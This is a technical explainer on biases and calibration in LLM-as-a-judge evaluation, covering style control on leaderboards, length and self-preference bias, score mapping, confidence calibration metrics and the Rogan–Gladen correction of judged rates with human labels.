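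### Style control on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength and assumes that

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group behind the leaderboard, added four style terms to this regression: the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. The regression estimates a coefficient for each difference along with a strength for each model, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

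Suppose two models have the same strength, but one formats its answers more heavily, and this adds 0.4 to its log-odds of winning. It wins 60% of the votes between them. That gives it a lead of about 70 points on the leaderboard's Elo scale, but the lead disappears when the leaderboard controls for style.

AlpacaEval and LMSYS adjust for length differently. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model and reports a win rate against one baseline, while LMSYS estimates one length effect for all models and reports a rating. People cast the votes on Chatbot Arena, so style control there corrects for human tastes rather than an LLM judge's.

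The set of controlled features varies too. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, adds the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for length, Markdown formatting and loading time. A model that writes cheerful answers full of emojis could lose its advantage under the first set of controls and keep it under the second.

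Arena, which hosts the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, acknowledges that the tone adjustment relies on observational data and that a positive tone may correlate with better answers. If the best models also tend to write the warmest answers, the regression can attribute some of their quality to tone and underrate them. An experiment that changed only the tone of an answer would avoid this problem.

### Soumik's comparison of nine strategies

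Soumik tested five judges on MT-Bench, on the misleading pairs of LLMBar and on a new set of controlled pairs. The nine strategies are a baseline (a plain prompt with no mitigation), swapping the answers, step-by-step reasoning, a scoring rubric, a reference answer, two kinds of ensemble, and two combinations. The main comparison covers the baseline and four others: swapping, the rubric, step-by-step reasoning, and a combination of all three.

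To measure style bias, Soumik created 50 pairs with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. The score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose. The first version of the paper reported scores of 0.76 to 0.92, but the Markdown version was always in the first position. After reviewers' comments, Soumik also ran the pairs in the opposite order and averaged the two results, which gave scores of 0.10 to 0.76.

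In the table, a positive length preference means that the judge favoured the longer answer. The last two columns show the mitigation with the highest agreement with the labels, and the change from the plain prompt:

| Judge | Style bias | Length preference | Best on MT-Bench | Best on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | +0.40 | Swapping (66.0% to 66.7%) | Rubric (83.5% to 84.0%) |
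| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | +0.24 | Combined (63.5% to 71.0%) | Step-by-step (80.0% to 83.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | Combined (58.0% to 69.5%) | Step-by-step (74.0% to 87.0%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | +0.44 | Combined (65.0% to 69.5%) | Step-by-step (66.5% to 70.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | Swapping (65.0% to 66.5%) | Step-by-step (73.4% to 76.4%) |

No mitigation was best for every judge. The combined strategy raised Llama's agreement by 4.5 points on MT-Bench but lowered it by 13 points on LLMBar. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, none of the gains on MT-Bench was statistically significant.

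Judges that agreed more with human labels were not always less biased, so higher agreement alone does not justify calling a judge "debiased". The combined strategy gave Claude its largest gain in agreement on MT-Bench, but Claude's style bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73. GPT-4o had almost no length preference with the plain prompt, but favoured longer answers by 0.26 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.28 with the combined strategy.

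Style bias was strongest for technical questions. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose Markdown every time, while on creative writing their scores were 0.25 and 0. Lists and headings probably help readers more in a worked solution than in a story, so part of the preference may be justified.

Soumik and a second human reader checked this on 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges other than GPT-4o. The two readers agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance. With 60 verdicts, the human rate also has a margin of error of at least 12 points. The check supports a bias in the judges with the highest rates, but it is weaker evidence for the judge at 73%.

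### How Soumik measured length preference

For the length preferences in the table, a model expanded 50 short answers without adding facts, and each judge compared each original with its expansion. The expansion was always in the first slot, but 16 of the 50 expansions were shorter than the originals, so the longer answer was first in 34 pairs and second in 16.

The first version of Soumik's paper measured length preference by subtracting the share of verdicts for the second answer from the share for the first, as if the first answer were always longer. A judge that always chose the longer answer would have scored 0.36 instead of 1. All five judges had negative scores, from −0.20 to −0.76, and Soumik concluded that they preferred concise answers. The revised version counts the words in each answer to check whether the judge chose the longer one. It reports that three judges favour longer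 answers, Claude leans towards shorter ones and GPT-4o is neutral. However, one of its main claims is still that judges generally prefer concise answers, which contradicts these results.

The finding reversed between the two versions. Soumik blames the old measure for confusing slot with length, but a rough check shows that some verdicts must also have changed. If Soumik had only rescored the same verdicts, the old and new scores together would determine how often each judge chose the longer answer in each group of pairs. For Claude with step-by-step reasoning, the score went from −0.62 to +0.06. To produce both scores from the same verdicts, the longer answer would have to win 17 more times than the shorter one in a group of only 16 pairs, which is impossible. GPT-4o's agreement with the LLMBar labels under the plain prompt also fell from 81.4% to 73.4%, which a new measure of length cannot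 explain.

With the plain prompt, rescoring alone could explain the change for every judge. If it does, the positive scores come mostly from the 16 failed expansions:

| Judge (plain prompt) | First version | Revised version | Implied lead of longer answers in the 34 pairs | Implied lead in the 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 | 4 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 | −3 | 15 |
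| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −22 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.20 | +0.44 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 | −7 | 5 |

An expansion that is shorter than the original may have been cut off or may have lost some of the content, and a judge that chose the longer answer would then have been right. On the 34 pairs that worked as intended, the two judges with the strongest length preference would have scored only about 0.12 and 0.18. These estimates assume that the plain-prompt verdicts stayed the same, so they give reason to doubt the revised scores but should not replace them.

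The revised measure still mixes length with position, because the judges saw these pairs in only one order with the plain prompt. A judge that always picked the first slot would score +0.36 even if it ignored length. Judging each pair in both orders, as Soumik did for style, would fix this.

A second test paired 25 thorough answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length. With the plain prompt, the judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. They can apparently detect missing content, but a judge that always picked the longer answer would have scored 100%.

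### Definitions of self-preference

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge ranks its own model's answer above a competitor's. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports this own-answer win rate but warns that it also rises when the model's answers are better. Its main measure compares judges on the same answer:

answer rank bias = average rank from outside judges − rank from the model's own judge

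If outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 1. If all of them rank it first, the bias is 0, even though the own-answer win rate is 100%. The study found self-preference among its judges by these measures.

Outside judges are not a neutral standard if they favour their own answers too. Suppose five models write equally good answers, and each model then ranks all five, putting its own first and the others in random order. Because each outside judge puts its own answer first, the outside judges give any other answer an average rank of 3.5, instead of the 3 that unbiased judges would give. The measured bias is therefore 2.5 places (3.5 minus 1), although the judge moved its own answer up by only 2 (from 3 to 1).

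A judge's general leniency can also look like self-preference. In the length-controlled results of Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large as the judge gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo's, while GPT-4 Turbo as the judge gave them 32.7%. Mistral Large also gave three other models an average of 7 points more than GPT-4 Turbo did, so only about 6 points of the 13-point gap are specific to its own answers. It ranked Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo above itself. GPT-4 Turbo isn't a neutral reference, because it was comparing the other models' answers with its own.

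*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines self-preference more strictly, as how much more often a judge prefers its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model. A judge that cannot solve a problem may accept a wrong solution no matter who wrote it. If it prefers its own wrong answers in 40% of cases and an equally capable model's wrong answers in 35%, its self-preference is 5 percentage points, not 40.

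Other researchers study preference within a model family, a group of related models, often from one company. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges never score their own outputs, so any preference has to come from the family relationship. Self-preference and family preference can point in opposite directions. In the first version of Soumik's paper, judges chose between answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the Gemini answers by 0.56, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written them, favoured Claude's by 0.22.

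The second result changes after allowing for the quality of the answers. GPT-4o and Llama, which belong to neither family, favoured Claude's answers by an average of 0.29. Relative to them, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own answers by 0.07, which is too little to mean much with 50 pairs.

### Why the results conflict

Several studies from 2026 found self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that process images as well as text, found it in every model, though only weakly in GPT-4o. Nine of the 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models also showed a preference within the family.

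*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether familiarity explains self-preference by comparing a judge's own outputs with other models' outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge. For the most predictable outputs, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 on programming tasks and 1.03 on health questions, where values above 1 indicate self-preference. Familiarity therefore did not explain self-preference on programming tasks, while hardly any self-preference remained in this group on health questions. Self-preference also grew with output length on both benchmarks, so a length limit could change the result of a self-preference test.

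Two other studies found little or no self-preference. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the judge GPT-OSS-120b had also written some of the summaries, but it showed no overall self-preference compared with the other judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that they and other models had selected from a shared list. The selections differed between models but contained no text in a model's own style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know which model had made a selection. After adjustment for quality and strictness, a small preference for other models' selections remained.

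These findings are compatible if self-preference depends on the wording of an answer, because the models in the last study all chose from the same list instead of writing their own answers. That study therefore does not show that judges are fair when they score essays or code. It also found that judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, even when the labels were false. Hiding the source removes the effect of labels, but not any preference a judge has for its own way of writing.

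## What "calibration" means for a judge

In measurement science, calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with a known standard, and adjusting the instrument is a separate step. Papers on LLM judges use "calibration" for the comparison, for several kinds of adjustment, and for a property of the judge's confidence. *VAL-Bench* (2025) uses it only for the comparison. Under the heading "evaluator calibration", it compares the judge's scores with 200 human annotations and adjusts nothing. Most papers would call this comparison human validation.

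Most other uses match one of these rows:

| What researchers do | The judge or its result is calibrated if |
|---|---|
| Average scores over answer orders or written explanations | the final score is the mean over all these calls |
| Refine the scoring instructions | its scores correlate more strongly with human scores |
| Convert its scores to the human scale | the converted scores have the same mean or distribution as human scores |
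| Adjust its confidence | it is right on 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence, and likewise at other levels |
| Adjust its confidence for different kinds of input | the same is true within each group, such as pairs whose first answer is longer |
| Correct a reported average with human labels | the corrected average has no systematic error |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses "calibration" in the sense given in the last row. Its "calibration dataset" is a labelled sample for estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

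### Averaging scores and refining the instructions

In 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues called three procedures "calibration". In one, multiple evidence calibration, the judge explains its reasoning before it scores the two answers, and the researchers average the scores from several such replies. In another, balanced position calibration, they average the scores over both orders of the answers. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 52.7% of questions when it scored first and explained afterwards, 56.5% when it explained first, and 58.7% when the researchers averaged the scores from three explain-first replies.

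Neither procedure uses human scores, so neither can correct a judge whose scores are too high. If the judge gives nearly every answer a 9, the averages will also be close to 9.

The third procedure, human-in-the-loop calibration, hands the most uncertain questions to people. The researchers measure uncertainty by the entropy of the judge's wins, ties and losses on a question, where each p is a share of the verdicts:

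entropy = −(p_win × log p_win + p_tie × log p_tie + p_loss × log p_loss)

Six wins give an entropy of 0, three wins and three losses give 0.69, and two of each outcome give the maximum of 1.10. When people took over the 20% of questions with the highest entropy, agreement rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, above the 71.7% average of the three human raters. But the labels were the majority verdicts of those same raters, and the method appears to use those verdicts as its answers on the 16 questions it hands over, so those answers always match the labels. If so, GPT-4 had been right on about 7 of those 16 questions and 43 of the other 64. Entropy did identify harder questions, but it did not make GPT-4 more accurate.

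Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, use "calibration" to mean writing better scoring criteria. Their method, AutoCalibrate, starts with texts that experts have scored. GPT-4 reads random samples of these and drafts criteria that would explain the scores. A program keeps the drafts that make GPT-4's scores correlate most strongly with the experts'. GPT-4 then revises the criteria using examples where its scores still differed greatly from the experts', and the program picks the best version.

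On SummEval summaries, AutoCalibrate's refined criteria raised the average Spearman correlation with the experts to 0.529, from 0.493 with no criteria in the prompt. G-Eval, which averages 20 replies, reached 0.514. AutoCalibrate selects criteria by correlation, so it can choose a set that makes every score two points too low.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) would class this as alignment, where a model's behaviour follows human preferences. It reserves "calibration" for predictions and confidence that match what happens, and notes that improving either alignment or calibration does not necessarily improve the other.

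### Mapping scores onto the human scale

Score mapping adjusts the judge's scores without changing the judge or its prompt. Researchers have people score a sample of the items the judge scored, fit a function that predicts the human scores from the judge's, and apply it to the judge's scores on new items.

Isotonic regression converts judge scores so that the squared difference between converted and human scores is as small as possible, while a higher judge score never gets a lower converted score. It starts with the mean human score for each judge score. If a judge score has a lower human mean than the next lower judge score, the method merges the two and gives both the mean of their combined human scores.

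Quantile matching ignores which human score belongs to which item and compares only the two distributions:

converted score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(judge's score))

F_J gives the share of items with that judge score or a lower one, and F_H⁻¹ finds the human score that marks off the same share. Here is an invented example with 100 answers, of which people gave 10 a 1, 20 a 2, 30 a 3 and 40 a 4:

| Judge's score | Answers | Mean human score | Isotonic regression | Quantile matching |
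|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.90 | 2.78 | 2 |
| 4 | 30 | 2.70 | 2.78 | 3 |
| 5 | 40 | 3.65 | 3.65 | 4 |

The judge gave 30 answers a 3 or lower, and people gave 30 answers a 2 or lower, so quantile matching turns a 3 into a 2. Isotonic regression maps 3 and 4 to the same value, because people slightly preferred the answers that the judge had scored 3 to those it had scored 4.

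*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression because its jury of three models graded more strictly than a panel of medical experts. The researchers fitted a separate function for each model and each criterion, using 330 expert evaluations. This made the jury's mean equal to the experts' by construction. The mapping raised the lower scores but could not raise a 5, the highest possible score, so it compressed the range. The gap between two systems' mapped scores is therefore not comparable with a gap between raw scores, even if the same jury produced both sets of scores.

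In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 methods on held-out items from five datasets with five-point scales. Their version of quantile matching, which updates with each new human label, ranked first overall, with a median error of 0.53 points compared with about 0.77 for raw scores. Stopping after 200 labelled examples was typically only 5% to 6% worse than the best point in the run. But no method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own rubric. A single function cannot correct a judge that is strict under one rubric and lenient under another.

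### What a mapping can and cannot change

A strictly increasing function preserves the order of the judge's scores. Isotonic regression can create ties, as it did with 3 and 4 above, but it never reverses two scores. Neither can correct the order when a judge ranks a poor answer above a good one. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, the median Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after mapping.

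Isotonic regression can, however, reverse the order of two systems' average scores. Suppose system X receives a 3, a 3 and a 5 from the judge in the table, and system Y receives three 4s. Y leads by 4.0 to 3.7. After isotonic regression, X leads by 3.1 to 2.8, although no two answers have swapped order. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant and adding another constant cannot reverse the order of the averages.

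Matching the human distribution also does not make individual scores right. In the invented data behind the table, quantile matching reproduces the human distribution exactly, but only 49 of the 100 converted scores equal the human score for the same answer. If the judge had assigned its scores at random, quantile matching would still reproduce the distribution, and about 30 scores would match by chance. Subasic and colleagues found that quantile matching raised the share of exact matches from about 42% to 55%, which still left almost half of the converted scores different from the human ones.

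Mapping can also worsen the match with human ratings for some items while improving it on average. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) used isotonic regression to bring models' emotion ratings closer to the distribution of human ratings. For three models, the match improved on 62% to 64% of texts. For the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the match got slightly worse.

Agreement between mapped judges does not show that they are accurate, either. Given enough data, isotonic regression would assign the human mean to every answer from a judge that scores at random, so two such judges would agree perfectly. In the diagnosis study, the jury members agreed more closely after mapping, partly because the researchers had fitted all three to the same expert scores.

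### A fixed anchor set for future judges

Papers rarely keep using the same judge, because new models appear constantly. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, propose a fixed set of 32 conversations to put future judges on one scale. The conversations come from CANDOR, a collection of recorded talks between strangers who afterwards answered survey questions about how well the talk had gone. Anyone who introduces a new judge runs it on these 32 items, then converts all its scores:

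converted score = human mean + (judge's score − judge's mean) × human SD ÷ judge's SD

The means and standard deviations (SD) come from the anchor set, where the human mean is 0.785 and the human SD is 0.094 on a scale of 0 to 1. If a new judge has a mean of 6 and an SD of 2 on the anchors, its score of 8 becomes 0.879.

Züfle and colleagues chose the anchors by searching 1,000 candidate sets for one that worked well across several judges. They measured success by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far scores would have to move, on average, for two distributions to match. On other CANDOR conversations, the conversion reduced the distance between judges' scores and people's scores from 0.69 to 0.48.

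They then applied the same conversion to 200 phone conversations about flight bookings, most of them between a person and an AI system. The average distance between judges' scores for overall success fell from 1.44 to 0.29. Some of this drop may be due to compression, since halving the spread of every judge's scores also reduces the distances between them.

The judges were still poor at comparing these calls. When asked which of two calls handled the task better, they were right on 38% to 65% of pairs, depending on the model and input. Always choosing the shorter call was right on 65%, and human raters agreed with each other on 84%. An anchor set can therefore remove a constant difference in strictness between two papers' judges if each judge is about as strict on the new items as on the anchors. It cannot reconcile judges that rank the systems differently, and putting scores on a shared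 scale does not make them valid.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

A judge's confidence is calibrated if a share p of the verdicts it gives with confidence p are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help find the wrong verdicts.

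The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence and compute the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score looks at each verdict separately, with an outcome of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

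Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three judges are each right on 70 of 100 verdicts. Judges B and C are right on 90% of one half of the verdicts and 50% of the other:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
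| Stated confidence | always 70% | 90% on one half, 50% on the other | 99% on one half, 80% on the other |
| ECE (0 is best) | 0 | 0 | 0.195 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

A and B have the same ECE, but only B's confidence would help a researcher decide which verdicts to check by hand. C is overconfident and has the worst ECE, yet its confidence separates right from wrong verdicts as well as B's does. Changing C's confidence values from 99% to 90% and from 80% to 50% would make C identical to B, but no such conversion would help A.

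ECE also depends on the choice of bins and on the exact formula. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common variant that squares the gaps, averages them, and takes the square root of the average. This variant would give C an error of 0.22 instead of 0.195.

Judge A may also favour the first answer. Suppose the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, and A picks it in 90% of those pairs but in only 50% of the others. A is still right 70% of the time, and its ECE is still 0, but it picks the first answer in 70% of its calls, a signed bias of 0.40. Its verdicts are right 64% of the time when it picks the first answer and 83% of the time when it picks the second.

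### Overconfident judges

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on the answer pairs of JudgeBench. They obtained confidence in three ways: by asking the model for it, by calling the model ten times and taking the share of votes for the most common verdict, or by using the probability the model assigned to its verdict.

Most models were overconfident. GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of pairs, and its ECE was 0.39 for stated confidence, 0.47 for ten votes and 0.45 for probabilities. Its Brier score for stated confidence was 0.40, whereas a judge that always stated 50% would score 0.25. The most accurate model, Qwen3-235B, was right on 77.4% of pairs and had an ECE of 0.12. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current judges.

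Some of the calibration errors may also be overstated. Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20.3% of pairs, although guessing between two answers would give about 50%. The study probably counted more than wrong choices as errors, for example verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places. If so, the ECE compares the judge's confidence in one verdict with its accuracy on a stricter test that it was not told about.

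Probabilities can be a poor measure of confidence for judges that write out their reasoning or return structured replies. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) report in *VERDI* that probabilities were above 0.999 when judges replied in a fixed data format. With three Qwen3.5 models, wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones (AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.49).

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, estimate confidence from the judge's internal state instead. While the judge processes the last token of its reply, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict whether the verdict was right, choosing the weights that gave the lowest Brier score on labelled verdicts. The method leaves the verdicts unchanged and takes about a tenth of the computation of ten repeated calls. It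 requires access to the model's internals, so it does not work with judges available only through a provider's interface.

The researchers trained the probes on one collection of answer pairs and tested them on two others. The table shows the ECE for two of the six main judges:

| | JudgeBench, stated confidence | JudgeBench, probe | RewardBench, stated confidence | RewardBench, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
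| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.106 |

For all six judges, the probe was better calibrated on JudgeBench and worse on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the reversal to RewardBench's easier pairs. A judge that is nearly always confident is also nearly always right on these pairs, so it looks well calibrated, while the more cautious probe looks underconfident. An ECE therefore describes a judge only on the items used to measure it, and a paper cannot take it from another benchmark.

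Some researchers calibrate a threshold instead of the judge's confidence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge gives no verdict when its uncertainty is above the threshold. The method uses labelled items to set the threshold so that, with high probability, the error rate among the remaining verdicts stays below a chosen limit. A judge could meet a 5% limit by abstaining on most items, so the share of items it judged matters as much as the limit.

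### Corrections in a new domain

Researchers can correct overconfidence by fitting a simple function to labelled verdicts. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the stated confidence by a constant. With a constant of 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether such corrections work outside the domain they come from. They used 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics, summarisation and code, and tried 1,176 transfers from one domain to another. In the main set of 448 transfers, which used eight small open models as judges, a correction counted as harmful if it made the Brier score worse than no correction:

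| Correction | Labels from | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | another domain | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | another domain | 13% |
| Platt scaling | the new domain | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | the new domain | 9% |

The corrections from another domain did worse even though the researchers fitted them on 24 labels and those from the new domain on only 16, so a shortage of labels does not explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model among the judges, started with better confidence estimates, which left more room for a correction to make them worse. Platt scaling from another domain raised its Brier score (lower is better) by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling from the new domain lowered it by 0.052.

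Afrin and Shihab found only a weak correlation between how much the share of correct answers differed across two domains and how badly a correction failed when transferred between them. The correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. Checking that two domains have similar accuracy is therefore no substitute for collecting labels in the new one. With 40 items per domain, the result of any single transfer is uncertain, and the averages are more informative.

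Better confidence estimates can also lead to worse decisions. In one test, the judge accepted an answer if its confidence was at least 50%. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains lowered many scores, and the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%. The study's penalty for wrong and missing decisions rose from 0.51 to 0.73. Anyone who corrects a judge's confidence has to choose the threshold again.

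### Errors that depend on the kind of input

A judge can be calibrated on average but overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) therefore defines a judge's bias for a particular group of pairs, such as those where the first answer is longer. In the definition, f is the probability the judge assigns to the first answer being better, and Y is 1 if people prefer that answer and 0 if they do not. The pairs in the group are divided into bands with similar values of f, and the error in each band is the absolute value of the average of Y − f. The bias is the largest of these errors. If the judge gives longer first answers in one band an average probability of 75% and people prefer them 65% of the time, the error in that band is 10 points. Multicalibration requires the bias to be small in every group.

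The paper's method, CaLLM, corrects the judge's confidence after judging. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and a program combines the difference between the two lists with the judge's stated confidence. An algorithm called MCGrad then uses human-labelled pairs to learn where the confidence is too high or too low, and adjusts it. The researchers can let MCGrad find the groups of pairs that need correcting, or specify which answer came first, which is longer and which comes from the judge's own model family. If the corrected probability crosses 50%, the verdict changes.

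The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. The median reduction in error was 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best median reductions by existing methods, including balanced position calibration and length control, were 36%, 22% and 31%. Naming the groups reduced the length error by a further 32% on average. Accuracy also rose by 4.6 percentage points on average.

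CaLLM learned from four fifths of each dataset, while most of the existing methods in this comparison need few or no human labels. Its remaining position error was 2.8% on the largest dataset, which has 73,900 labelled pairs, and 13.4% on the smallest, which has 709. Part of this difference comes from random variation in the small sample.

CaLLM removes bias only relative to the people who supplied the labels, and it does not require the judge to give the same verdict when the answers swap places. Correcting the confidence of judge A, from the earlier example, would replace 70% with 64% when it picks the first slot and with 83% when it picks the second. The average probability for the first slot would then be 50%, as it should be. But both corrected figures are above 50%, so no verdict changes, and A would still pick the first slot in 70% of its calls. A paper would therefore report a fair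 win rate if it averaged the probabilities, but not if it counted verdicts.

In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fit a regression that predicts human ratings from the judge's score and features such as length and sentiment. The regression both maps the scores and corrects for those features. They write that well-calibrated scores are by definition free of position bias relative to humans. They define calibration for the probability of each outcome, so the claim is true of average probabilities, but it does not extend to verdicts, or to a judge like A whose confidence is calibrated only in the verdicts it gives.

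### Wording that makes the claim clear

A paper that mentions a "calibrated judge" has to specify what the researchers adjusted, which standard they used, how many labelled items they had and where those items came from. It should also report results on items not used in the adjustment. Fiedler adds that researchers should state whether all the tested models share one correction or each has its own, and should justify a shared one. Some papers need more than one description. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), for example, has the judge score individual traits under a rubric and then maps the result onto the distribution of human scores.

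Depending on the procedure, any of these invented sentences would be clear enough:

- "We averaged six scores per answer, three in each order, and used no human labels."
- "We chose the scoring criteria that gave the highest Spearman correlation with 200 expert scores, and report the correlation on 300 other items."
- "We converted the judge's scores with isotonic regression, fitted to 300 human scores from the same task, and averaged them after conversion."
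- "On 500 labelled pairs from this benchmark, the judge's stated confidence has an ECE of 0.04 with ten equal bins and a Brier score of 0.15. We did not change its verdicts."
- "We corrected the judge's probabilities for answer order and length, using 2,000 labelled pairs, and report average probabilities instead of counted verdicts."
- "We left all verdicts unchanged and corrected each system's average score with 200 human labels for that system."

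## Correcting a judged score with human labels

If people label a small sample of a system's answers, researchers can estimate how often the judge errs on that system's answers and correct the system's judged score. The rest of the test set needs only the judge's verdicts.

### The correction formula

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate in the earlier formula for the expected judged rate gives:

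judged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends:

corrected rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening, and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The divisor is Youden's index, or J, which must be above zero.

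In this invented example, the correction reverses the order of two systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged rate | 70% | 72% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| J | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Corrected rate | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| Corrected rate using A's error rates for both | 71.4% | 74.3% |

For B, the calculation is (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.42 ÷ 0.65 = 0.646. B leads by 2 points in the judge's verdicts but trails by about 7 after correction, because the judge is more lenient with B's answers. If researchers estimate the error rates on A's answers and use them for both systems, B still appears to lead by 3 points.

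### The uncertainty of a corrected rate

A corrected rate varies with the choice of test answers and with the choice of labelled answers. Its confidence interval has to include both:

variance = [judged rate × (1 − judged rate) ÷ n + (1 − corrected rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m₀ + corrected rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

Here n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the labelled sample. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance in each direction. For small samples, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds a few artificial observations to each count and shifts the interval's centre slightly.

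Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers from each system in the example, and people label 200 other randomly chosen answers from each. Without the small-sample adjustments, the interval is 64% to 79% for A and 57% to 73% for B. If the samples are independent, the interval for A's lead is −4 to 18 points. The labels cast doubt on B's lead but don't establish that A is better.

An interval that ignores the judge's errors is narrower than a corrected one, but it usually misses the true rate. In the paper's simulations, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

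With 200 human labels, researchers could also ignore the judge and report the share of the labeled answers that people accepted. For A, this would give a margin of error of 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the corrected rate. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85% before the corrected rate can be more precise than the labels alone, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven judges in the paper was accurate enough on data from Chatbot Arena, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons are easier.

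The formula can still reduce human labeling if the judge's error rates are the same from one system to the next, because people then don't have to label each new system's answers.

### Shared and system-specific labels

When two systems share one set of error rates, the difference between their corrected rates is the judged gap divided by J. In the example, B's lead of 2 points becomes 2 ÷ 0.70, or 2.9 points. Dividing by a positive number can't change the sign, so a correction with shared error rates can't fix the order if the judge has ranked the two systems wrongly.

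They can also make a wrong result look more certain. Fiedler shows that any mismatch in the judge's error rates is multiplied by 1 ÷ J. In the example, the judge's greater leniency adds about 6.8 points to B's judged rate. Correcting B's rate with A's error rates turns this into a 9.7-point error, the difference between 64.6% and 74.3%.

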